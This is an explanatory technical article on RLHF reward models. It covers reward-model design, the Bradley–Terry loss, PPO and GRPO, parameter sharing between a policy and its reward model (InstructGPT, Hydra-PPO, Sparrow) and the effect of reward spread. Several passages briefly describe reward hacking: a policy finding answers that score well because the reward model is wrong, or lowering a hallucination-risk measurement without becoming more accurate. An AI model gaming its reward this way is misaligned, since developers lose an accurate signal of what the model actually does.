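# Reward models in language model training: sharing parameters with the policy, and weighting several rewards

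## What are a reward model, a policy and a combined reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It needs at least two models, a policy and a reward model. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. The *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a number, how well people would like that answer. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers who want several qualities at once, such as correctness and safety, often score each one separately and use a weighted sum of the scores as a *combined reward*.

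Developers therefore have to decide how much of its network the reward model should share with the policy, and how to combine several scores into one. Both decisions affect what the policy learns to do, which may differ from what the developers intended.

### One prompt through the pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for much of the later work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built and gives sample prompts modelled on those of OpenAI's customers. One asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

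The *base model* here is GPT-3, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet. Given the career prompt, it might answer, or it might continue with more requests like it, since web pages contain both. Supervised fine-tuning makes an answer more likely. A contractor writes a good list of five ideas, and the model is trained to produce text like it. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors.

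Next, the fine-tuned model writes four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. The ranking gives preference pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so four answers make six pairs and nine make 36. The reward model trains on these pairs, which OpenAI collected from about 33,000 prompts. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this.

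People take no part in the reinforcement learning step. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels. Labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. Developers still use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek lists both in the model card for its V4 models of 2026, though it trains several specialist models this way and then merges their skills into one model.

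Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model stands in for labellers by splitting their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for those in the held-out group. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so human disagreement probably explains much of the reward models' error.

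### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each position the top of the stack produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. An output layer (the *unembedding*) converts this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take off the output layer and put in its place a much smaller one that produces a single number. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it as

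r(x, y) = h · W

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the vector at the last position of the two joined together, and W a column of weights as long as h. The last position is the natural one to read, because it is the only one from which the network can look back over the whole answer.

The reward model's new output layer is much smaller than the one it replaces. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, used a version of GPT-2 with vectors of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An output layer with those dimensions has about 64 million weights, while the new one has 1,280. The new weights start at random, but the layers below start with the language model's weights, so nearly all of the reward model's knowledge of language comes from the language model.

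### Why only differences between scores matter

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent absolute score, which is why the data consists of comparisons. To learn scores from comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, derives the training loss from it. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

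P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the loss for a pair is −log P(winner beats loser). Training lowers the loss by pushing the winner's score up relative to the loser's.

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A wins is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Adding 100 to both scores leaves their difference at 1, so the probability and the losses stay the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 102 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good.

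Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. So a career answer that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a coding answer that scores 2. The loss does determine the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which is the log of the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

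Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over answers from the starting model, which also changes the unit. Xiao and Zhu point out that the reward model learns from pairs of answers but scores each answer alone during reinforcement learning.

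### The objective

If the policy simply maximised the reward model's score, it would sooner or later find answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. (The name for this is *reward hacking*.) The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the prompts and the policy's answers. π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model, which for InstructGPT was the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers that the policy generates. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

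In practice, the penalty can be subtracted directly from each answer's score. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the natural log of that ratio is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer's score drops by about 0.23.

Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep some variety in the answers and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's predictions are valid, since the reward model was trained only on answers from models close to the starting model. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also helped define the task, because labellers judged the style of a passage while the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the starting model, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to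 reach a chosen divergence.

The objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this solution to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning algorithms for language models mostly share one core step. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same textbook, reduces this step to a product of two things: the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more likely, and a single number for how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Raw rewards work badly as this number because their zero point is arbitrary, so algorithms use the *advantage*, which is how much better the answer did than some point of comparison. The two algorithms below differ mainly in how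 they get that point of comparison.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses a *value function* for this. The value function is another network that predicts, partway through an answer, the reward the whole answer will get. The advantage measures how much better the result is than that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each update. It computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and ignores any gain from moving that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit or penalty. The value function is easy to confuse with the reward model, partly because Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of it.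 Unlike the reward model, which stays fixed while the policy trains, the value function keeps changing because it has to predict the rewards of the current policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the reward model adds to every answer for a prompt, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The KL penalty is added directly to the loss and does not change the advantages. GRPO saves the memory of one large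 network but often needs far more answers per prompt, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the book version of the chapters.

### Degrees of sharing

With PPO, a developer may have four networks in memory: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. All four are built from language models, often the same one, which makes it tempting to merge some of them. The table lists the options for the reward model and the policy, from the least parameter sharing to the most. The *trunk* is the stack of layers below the outputs.

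| Arrangement | What the two have in common | Effect of a policy update on the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models from different bases | Nothing by design | None |
| Separate copies of one base | Starting weights | None |
| Frozen shared trunk, separate adapters | Most weights, all of them fixed | None |
| Jointly trained trunk, two heads | Every layer except the outputs | Scores can shift |
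| One self-judging model | All weights | Scores can shift |

The last column shows whether a fixed answer, such as one career list, gets a different score after a round of policy training. In the first three arrangements, the score stays the same.

A developer can easily get a reward model with a different base from the policy's by using an existing language model as a judge. Xiao and Zhu report strong results from this. Such a judge is usually a *generative reward model*, which keeps its normal output layer and writes out a verdict, from which the developer reads a score. InstructGPT is a borderline case because its reward model and policies all came from the GPT-3 family, but networks of different sizes cannot start from the same weights. Its reward model had 6 billion parameters and scored policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model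 at the larger size could be unstable.

Ziegler and colleagues used separate copies of one base model for the reward model and the policy. *DeepSeekMath* uses a similar setup. Its reward model was trained from a 7-billion-parameter base model, and its policy had already undergone supervised fine-tuning from the same base.

The main argument for a shared trunk is that it saves memory. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated that ordinary PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model would need 220 gigabytes of memory per processor, when each processor had 80. Adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights attached to a frozen network, reduce this requirement. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) builds its reward models by training only adapters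 on a frozen language model.

Santacroce and colleagues went further and ran all of PPO on one trunk with two output heads, one for text and one for reward. The trunk carries one adapter for the policy and another for the value function. Turning off the policy's adapter gives the starting model, and turning off the value function's adapter gives the reward model. Their design uses two of the arrangements in turn. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train the trunk on both jobs at once, with the reward loss weighted at a tenth of the text loss, and then freeze it.

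A bigger step is to keep training the shared trunk during reinforcement learning, which Ziegler and colleagues tried in 2019 without success. Schulman and colleagues allow the policy and the value function to share layers and give a combined loss for training them. This is only a partial precedent, because a value function should change when the policy does, while a reward model is supposed to represent what people think of an answer, and training the policy doesn't change that.

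A self-judging model has no separate reward head; the same weights write the answers and then the verdicts on them. DeepSeek-V4 does this at scale, using the policy as the generative reward model for tasks where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one, according to the technical write-up *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026).

### Several rewards, one number

So far there has been one score per answer. A developer may instead have several *sub-rewards*, each for one aspect of the answer. Xiao and Zhu suggest one reward model for factual accuracy and another for completeness; a sub-reward could equally come from a rule or a software test. The simplest way to combine k of them is the *weighted sum*, also called linear scalarisation:

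r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each rᵢ is a sub-reward and each wᵢ a fixed weight that the developer chooses.

Sub-rewards are combined into a single number because an update can't make the same response both more and less likely. Suppose a list of career ideas has an advantage of +1 on accuracy and −1 on completeness. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on completeness, the total is +0.4 and training makes the list more likely. Swapping the weights changes the total to −0.4, and training makes the list less likely. One could compute a separate update for each sub-reward, but the updates would still have to be combined because the policy has only one set of parameters. For the plain policy gradient, adding the updates with weights wᵢ gives exactly the same step as adding the rewards with those weights.

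With a single reward model, the choice falls to the labellers, who have to decide which of two answers is better overall when one is more helpful and the other more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues faced this choice when users asked for something potentially harmful. They had labellers put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. The InstructGPT reward model therefore learned to put helpfulness first, with no explicit weight that a developer could look up or change.

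## What happens when the reward model and the policy share layers?

The earliest account of sharing layers between a language model policy and its reward model is a short passage in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work on GPT-2. They tried to train one network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the reward, and expected this to help for several reasons.

One reason to share layers was that reinforcement learning might act as an auxiliary task, meaning a second task that improves a network's performance on the main one. The reward model has few labels to learn from, and shared layers that also learn to write good summaries may develop features that help in judging them. Joint training might also keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it, since the reward output could use whatever the shared layers learned from the policy's training. Sharing would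 also save computation, because one pass through the shared layers could serve both outputs.

Researchers tried several times to share layers between the reward model and the policy, but the attempts failed and they kept the networks separate. They attribute the failures to a massive imbalance between the data for the two tasks. They give no numbers for the failed runs, so readers can't tell how far the reward model's accuracy fell or whether the policy also got worse.

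### Few labels, many episodes

The reward model trained on at most 60,000 labels, each recording which of four answers a labeller liked best. The policy trained on 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one generated answer. That is at least 33 episodes per label, and 400 on the style tasks, where 5,000 labels were enough.

The gap is smaller if one counts weight updates. For summarisation, the reward model used 32 samples per update, so one pass over 60,000 labels makes 1,875 updates. The policy made four updates on each batch of 512 episodes, or about 15,600 in all, which is still eight times as many as the reward model.

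Suppose both sets of updates go into one trunk. If all the reward updates come first, the 15,600 policy updates that follow change the layers beneath a reward output that was fitted to the old layers. If the developer spreads the reward updates out, each one has to correct the drift from eight policy updates. Giving both tasks the same number of updates takes eight passes over the labels, and giving them the same number of examples takes 33.

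Ziegler and colleagues trained for only one pass over the labels, even with a separate reward model, to avoid overfitting. The labels were noisy, and two labellers agreed on the best of four summaries of a Reddit post only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A network with 774 million weights trained on such labels for 33 passes can memorise individual choices, including arbitrary ones, and get worse at judging new answers.

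Training the policy for fewer episodes would have narrowed the gap, but it would also have made the policy worse. In a test with a known true reward function and an estimate of the best possible policy, the trained policy still fell significantly short after 2 million episodes, and longer training closed most of the shortfall.

In the runs that worked, policy updates never changed the reward model's weights. When labellers kept judging the policy's latest answers during training, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, they started from the base model, gave it a new random output layer and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. The reward model could therefore adapt to changes in the policy only through new labels.

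Later work fits their diagnosis. When a program can check every answer, every episode gets a label. In this setting, *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) both report that training one model to solve problems and judge solutions makes it better at solving problems. But scarce labels may not be the whole explanation, because two tasks can produce conflicting updates to shared weights even when both have plenty of data.

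### How one task disturbs the other

Take a trunk with weights θ. Write g_π for the gradient of the policy's loss with respect to θ, and g_r for the gradient of the reward model's loss. (A gradient points in the direction that raises a loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way.) A policy update with step size η changes the reward model's loss by about

−η (g_r · g_π)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training the policy also lowers the reward model's loss, which is the auxiliary-task effect that Ziegler and colleagues hoped for. If the gradients point in opposing directions, training the policy raises that loss.

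Individual scores can change in either case. Suppose the trunk turns answer A into the vector (1, 2) and answer B into (0.8, 2.6), and the reward output has weights (0.5, 0.25). A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.05. If a policy update then changes the vectors to (1.4, 1.8) and (0.7, 2.5), A scores 1.15 and B scores 0.975. Training now favours A, although neither text has changed and no labeller has looked at them again.

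Freezing the trunk rules this out. The policy then learns only through its own adapter, which the system switches off to compute the reward. The formula for the reward doesn't include the adapter's weights, so the derivative of the reward with respect to them is exactly zero.

Freezing the trunk saves memory and computation, but the reward model then cannot improve along with the policy. As training continues, the policy writes new kinds of answers, and the frozen reward model may score them incorrectly.

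### Four models in memory

Without shared layers, PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model needs 252 gigabytes (GB) of memory in a common set-up, before counting the intermediate results of the computation. At two bytes per weight, each of PPO's four networks takes 14 GB, or 56 GB in total. Two of them, the policy and the value function, are being trained, which requires a further two bytes per weight for the gradient and 12 bytes for the optimiser's working data. This adds 98 GB for each of the two.

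Santacroce and colleagues split the optimiser's data across eight processors, which cuts the 12 bytes to 1.5. By the same arithmetic, each processor must hold about 105 GB, which is still too much. Their own estimate, scaled up from a smaller model, is 112 GB.

Adapters avoid most of the memory needed for gradients and optimiser data. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of the size they used, built from matrices 128 numbers wide, adds about 1 million, and only those are trained. With adapters on the policy and the value function, the models took 53.2 GB. The four frozen copies account for nearly all of that, so saving much more memory requires merging them.

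Santacroce and colleagues replaced the four copies with two by switching adapters off, which saved about 20% of the memory with no loss of quality. Their single-trunk design, Hydra-PPO, needs only one copy. They also tried a variant where the policy and value function share an adapter.

| Method, 7-billion-parameter Llama | Full copies | Memory for models | Batch size | Seconds per sample | Average win rate |
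| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with adapters | 4 | 53.2 GB | 1 | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| Hydra-PPO, two adapters | 1 | 15.9 GB | 4 | 6.47 | 55.5% |
| Hydra-PPO, one joint adapter | 1 | 14.3 GB | 4 | 5.01 | 46.5% |

The memory and timing figures come from one dataset of StackExchange questions and answers. The win rates are averages over four datasets, with GPT-4 judging each method against the others. Hydra-PPO used 71 GB of memory in total, against 68 GB for PPO with adapters, because the team used the memory it freed for larger batches. The larger batches made Hydra-PPO 65% faster per sample.

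### Did sharing cost any quality?

At 7 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO did better than PPO with separate copies, though probably by less than the published average lead of 4.8 points. The paper gives Hydra-PPO a win rate of 61.6% on the summarisation dataset, but the head-to-head results for that dataset average to 55.9% when a tie counts as half a win. This is just below the 56.7% for PPO with separate copies. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for the other three datasets. On this calculation, Hydra-PPO's overall lead is about 3 points.

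At 1.3 billion parameters the order was reversed, with 52.3% for Hydra-PPO and 56.6% for separate copies. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity for both jobs. The loss seems to come from the joint training stage before reinforcement learning, when the trunk is not yet frozen and the two jobs can still interfere. After that stage alone, the small two-headed model won 43.5% of its comparisons, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. At 7 billion parameters the two models did equally well.

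The same stage gives the best evidence for the auxiliary-task idea. At 7 billion parameters, the reward output of the two-headed model was more accurate than a separate reward model on all four datasets. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.5% on a collection of open-source chat data, and by 0.05 to 1.9 points on the other three. Each training example was a pair of answers that served as a comparison, with the better answer also serving as a text to imitate, so the two tasks had equal amounts of data. Santacroce and colleagues credit this balance for avoiding the overfitting that Ziegler and colleagues ran into. However, this method can't use ordinary demonstrations, which have no worse answer attached.

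This doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because the two tasks never trained the same layers during reinforcement learning. It is also hard to attribute the higher win rates to sharing itself, because Hydra-PPO started from a different model and used a different, usually more accurate, reward model. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that the better reward model explains the higher win rates.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from Google, gives more evidence on the narrower question of whether adapters can replace full training. It used six datasets and models from the PaLM 2 and Gemini families. With adapters, reward model training needed 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full training, and reinforcement learning needed 74% to 80%. On the largest PaLM 2 model trained, with the best adapter size for each task, quality was about the same as with full training: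 61.3% against 63.0% on helpfulness, 98.2% against 96.6% on harmlessness, and 86.5% against 87% on summaries of Reddit posts.

On the smallest model, adapters did worse than full training. The paper calls the shortfall marginal, but the win rate on the Reddit summaries was 31.7% with adapters and 48.4% with full training. Together with Hydra-PPO's result at 1.3 billion parameters, this suggests that such savings work less well on small models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, is more optimistic. It cites a report that even the smallest adapters match full training in reinforcement learning, and an argument from information theory that reinforcement learning updates need little capacity.

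### Sharing with the value function is a separate question

Many shared networks in this literature combine the policy with the value function but not with the reward model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, for example, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model to write questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. To save memory, they froze the first 64 of the model's 80 layers and let the policy and the value function share parameters. The value function was a small network with two hidden layers that took the final vectors from the shared layers as input.

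The reward came from a separate classifier with 1.4 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. Training succeeded in raising the share of questions that provoked an offensive reply from 3.7% to as much as 42%. But policy updates couldn't change the classifier's weights, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a policy can share layers with its reward model.

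A value function that shares layers with the policy has much more training data than a reward model that does. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that after each batch, PPO fits the value function to that batch's rewards, with a target at every token. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, 2 million episodes with summaries of up to 75 tokens would give up to 150 million targets, whereas the reward model had 60,000 human labels. The targets within one answer are far from independent because they all derive from the same reward, but nobody has to label them.

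The joint-adapter version of Hydra-PPO switches the adapter off to compute the reward, so the scores of fixed answers can't change. Its value function also has as much data as the policy. Neither of the problems described so far can therefore arise between the policy and the reward model. Yet this version won only 46.5% of its comparisons, while the model it started from won 48.5%. Santacroce and colleagues found it highly unstable and needed several attempts to find workable settings.

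On StackExchange, the joint-adapter policy began repeating its answers. Even its own reward output scored the starting model higher, by 54% to 46%, while the two-adapter version beat the same starting model by 89% to 11%. A policy exploiting a flaw in the reward model would have scored higher, so this looks like a failure to optimise the reward at all. Santacroce and colleagues think that merging the two roles amplified PPO's usual instability. On two of the four datasets, however, the joint version improved on its starting model.

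Experiments outside language show similar trouble. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) compares separate and shared transformers for the policy and the value function. Separate transformers trained stably. A shared one did about as well when frozen during value updates, but training collapsed otherwise. The researchers attribute this to conflicting gradients, because the policy is trained to raise the reward while the value function is trained to reduce its prediction error. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a model to navigate industrial sites from sound and depth data, uses a related remedy: the value function takes in the trunk's vectors, but its gradients don't flow back into the trunk, so only the policy's loss changes the trunk.

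Gradient size can also cause trouble. Suppose the value is v = w · h, where h is the trunk's output vector and w is the output layer's weights, and the loss is e²/2, where e is the error in v. The gradient for w is e times h, and the gradient passed down to the trunk is e times w. *S3AC* (2026) points out that a new output layer has small weights, so the output layer gets a large gradient and the trunk a small one. Training code usually shrinks all the gradients together when their total size passes a limit, so a large gradient in the output layer also shrinks the updates to the trunk. For the value function, *S3AC* raised this limit from 1 to 10 and used five times the policy's learning rate. Such separate settings would be harder to arrange with a jointly trained trunk. A reward output also multiplies h by a set of weights, so it could cause the same difficulty, in addition to having few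 labels.

Papers differ on whether the value function shares layers with the policy. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a full second copy of the model as the value function and trains it for one pass over a dataset before policy training begins. *CLaaS* (2026) includes a PPO baseline with an 8-billion-parameter model and adapters, where the value function shares the policy's trunk and learning rate.

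### Sharing between policy and reward model in use

DeepMind shared layers between the policy and its reward models in Sparrow, a dialogue model built on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the design. All the models use the same bottom 64 of 80 layers, which stay frozen after pretraining, and each has its own top 16. The reward models' top layers are trained on human judgements and then frozen before reinforcement learning, during which only the policy's top layers change.

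The design lets five models run at once, three of them reward models. Five complete networks would need 400 layers in memory. A shared 64-layer trunk with five separate 16-layer tops needs 64 + 5 × 16 = 144, or 36% as many. Sixteen layers also give each reward model more room to specialise than a single output layer would, which may matter when one predicts people's preferences and another detects broken rules.

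Some recent designs derive a reward from inside the policy's network. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), a frozen language model has three adapters: one plans searches, one selects evidence and one writes the answer. A small network uses measurements of the model's attention layers to estimate the risk that the answer is made up. This network is trained on examples of true and false answers and then frozen. Its output is multiplied by 0.08 and subtracted from the task reward.

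Even with both the language model and the small network frozen, the scores for a given text can change, because the adapters alter the attention layers that the measurements come from. If the adapters are on during measurement, training can lower the estimated risk by changing the activations without making the text any more accurate. Taking the measurements with the adapters off would prevent this, but would require an extra pass through the model.

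Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, return to the idea that a reward model should change as the policy does. Their reward model is a separate network with a frozen trunk. A small trainable attention module takes the vectors from the policy's last layer as input, and its output is mixed with the reward model's own vector. At first the mix is almost entirely the reward model's vector, but the attention module's output gets more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, the method trains the attention module and the reward model's output layer.

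This method creates training pairs without new human labels. For each prompt, the reward model scores a group of answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring become the winner and loser of a new pair. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores within a group further apart. Creating pairs this way avoids the shortage that Ziegler and colleagues blamed, but the reward model is now trained partly on its own rankings, so if it ranks two answers wrongly, training can reinforce the mistake.

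With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining just the output layer, without the policy's vectors, gave 31.0%. Replacing those vectors with random noise gave 25.4%, and using them without training the new module gave 24.4%, both below the unmodified reward model's 28.4%. The gain therefore depends on information from the policy and on training the module to use it.

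The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, which would be unlikely if it were only growing more confident in its own mistakes. But language models produced both the preferences in that dataset, UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval's verdicts, so both results measure agreement with AI judges. The policy also moved further from its starting point than it did with the ordinary reward model, which makes a check by human raters more important. Because the score now depends on the policy's internal vectors as well as the text, the same answer can get a different reward after an update, even though the two models share no weights.

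## How closely should a separate reward model match the policy?

A developer who gives the reward model its own weights still has to choose which network to start it from, how large to make it, and whether to keep training it alongside the policy. These choices affect how similar the reward model is to the policy it scores.

### What the reward model needs to know

One argument for starting both models from the same pretrained network is that they will have learned the same facts from pretraining. Suppose the policy's training data gave 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the reward model's data never mentioned the bridge. The policy writes one answer that gives 1932, and another that gives 1923 in a more confident tone and with some invented detail. The reward model can't check the year, so its scores depend on things like tone and detail. If the false answer scores higher, training makes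 it more likely, even though the policy had learned the right year. Meta gave a similar reason for starting Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model.

The argument only requires the reward model to know at least as much as the policy, and a larger or newer network could too. Giving both models the same starting point also means they share mistakes. If both learned the wrong year, 1923, the reward model will favour it. Knowledge is also not enough if the preference labels don't favour accurate answers. Labellers who don't look up the year may prefer the confident answer, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

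Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting points for InstructGPT's reward model. Mostly for historical reasons, they settled on a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public language datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised fine-tuned model gave similar results. All three had the same pretraining, so they probably had much the same knowledge. The comparison suggests that the stage of fine-tuning matters little, but it doesn't test a reward model with less knowledge than the policy.

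In a more direct test, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well reward models tell correct math solutions from incorrect ones, using a benchmark where half the solutions are correct. Five ordinary reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which saw only the problem and the solution, scored between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that also saw the correct answer scored 89%. Part of the gap may come from the test's format, since ordinary reward models learn from comparisons and their scores have no fixed zero point. Still, the result suggests that developers can supply missing knowledge through the reward model's input instead of its weights, at least for problems with known answers.

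### A small reward model for a large policy

InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to score the outputs of policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues thought a 175-billion-parameter reward model might predict the labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function.

A larger reward model would also have required more computation. The largest policy and its frozen starting copy together have 350 billion weights. A reward model and value function of 6 billion each add only 12 billion, whereas 175-billion versions would double the total to 700 billion. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of the policy's size.

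In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models produced equally strong policies. But the argument about facts implies that a 6-billion-parameter reward model should be poor at predicting which facts a 175-billion-parameter policy has learned. The published results don't settle whether it is. InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but these figures come from tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. A reward model can check such answers against the prompt without having learned many facts itself.

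### Spread as well as accuracy

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this spread affects how fast a policy can learn.

Take four possible answers to one prompt, two policies and two reward models.

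| Answer | Strong policy's probability | Weak policy's probability | Score from the spaced reward model | Score from the bunched reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 30% | 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | 40% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Fair | 30% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both reward models rank every pair correctly, and both use the full range from 0 to 1. But the strong policy almost never writes gibberish, and the bunched model barely separates the other three answers. Over the strong policy's answers, the variance of the scores is 0.096 for the spaced model and 0.00024 for the bunched model, which is 400 times smaller.

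In the simplest kind of policy, each answer y has its own adjustable number, a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. The gradient of the average reward with respect to that logit is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. For the excellent answer, this is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 with the spaced model and 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 with the bunched one. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the answer's probability from 30% to 33.7% with the spaced model, but only to 30.2% with the bunched one.

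With a KL penalty, longer training doesn't make up the difference. The best policy under the standard objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy. With β at 0.1, the strong policy would end up giving the excellent answer 97.6% of the time under the spaced model and 36.2% of the time under the bunched one. Multiplying the bunched scores by 20 would restore the gaps between the three likely answers, but it would also put a rare gibberish answer almost 20 points below them. Another prompt might also need a different multiplier.

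The comparison reverses for the weak policy, whose scores have a variance of 0.138 under the spaced model and 0.240 under the bunched one. This policy's main problem is that it writes gibberish, and the bunched model pushes it away from gibberish more strongly. So the better reward model depends on the policy, even when both reward models rank every answer correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance across the training prompts. Dividing this variance by 400 therefore multiplies the minimum time by about 7. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that would let it grow quickly. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof assumes exact gradients and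 very small steps.

It can be proved that, for a simple policy with one logit per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast. Training is fast if the inaccurate model gives a much higher score to one good answer that the policy already writes sometimes.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so for a group with one excellent, one good and one fair answer, the spaced and bunched models give identical advantages. But the division also magnifies noise. An error of 0.03 in one score could swap the excellent and good answers under the bunched model, but would hardly matter under the spaced one. Razin and colleagues report that the practical lessons of their theory also apply to GRPO.

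Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and treated an existing reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. Raising the share of the policy's own answers from 0% to 100% doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630. It also raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and lowered accuracy on the other models' answers from 76.2% to 63.0%. The usual benchmarks use other models' answers, so a developer relying on them would have picked the reward model least suited to this policy.

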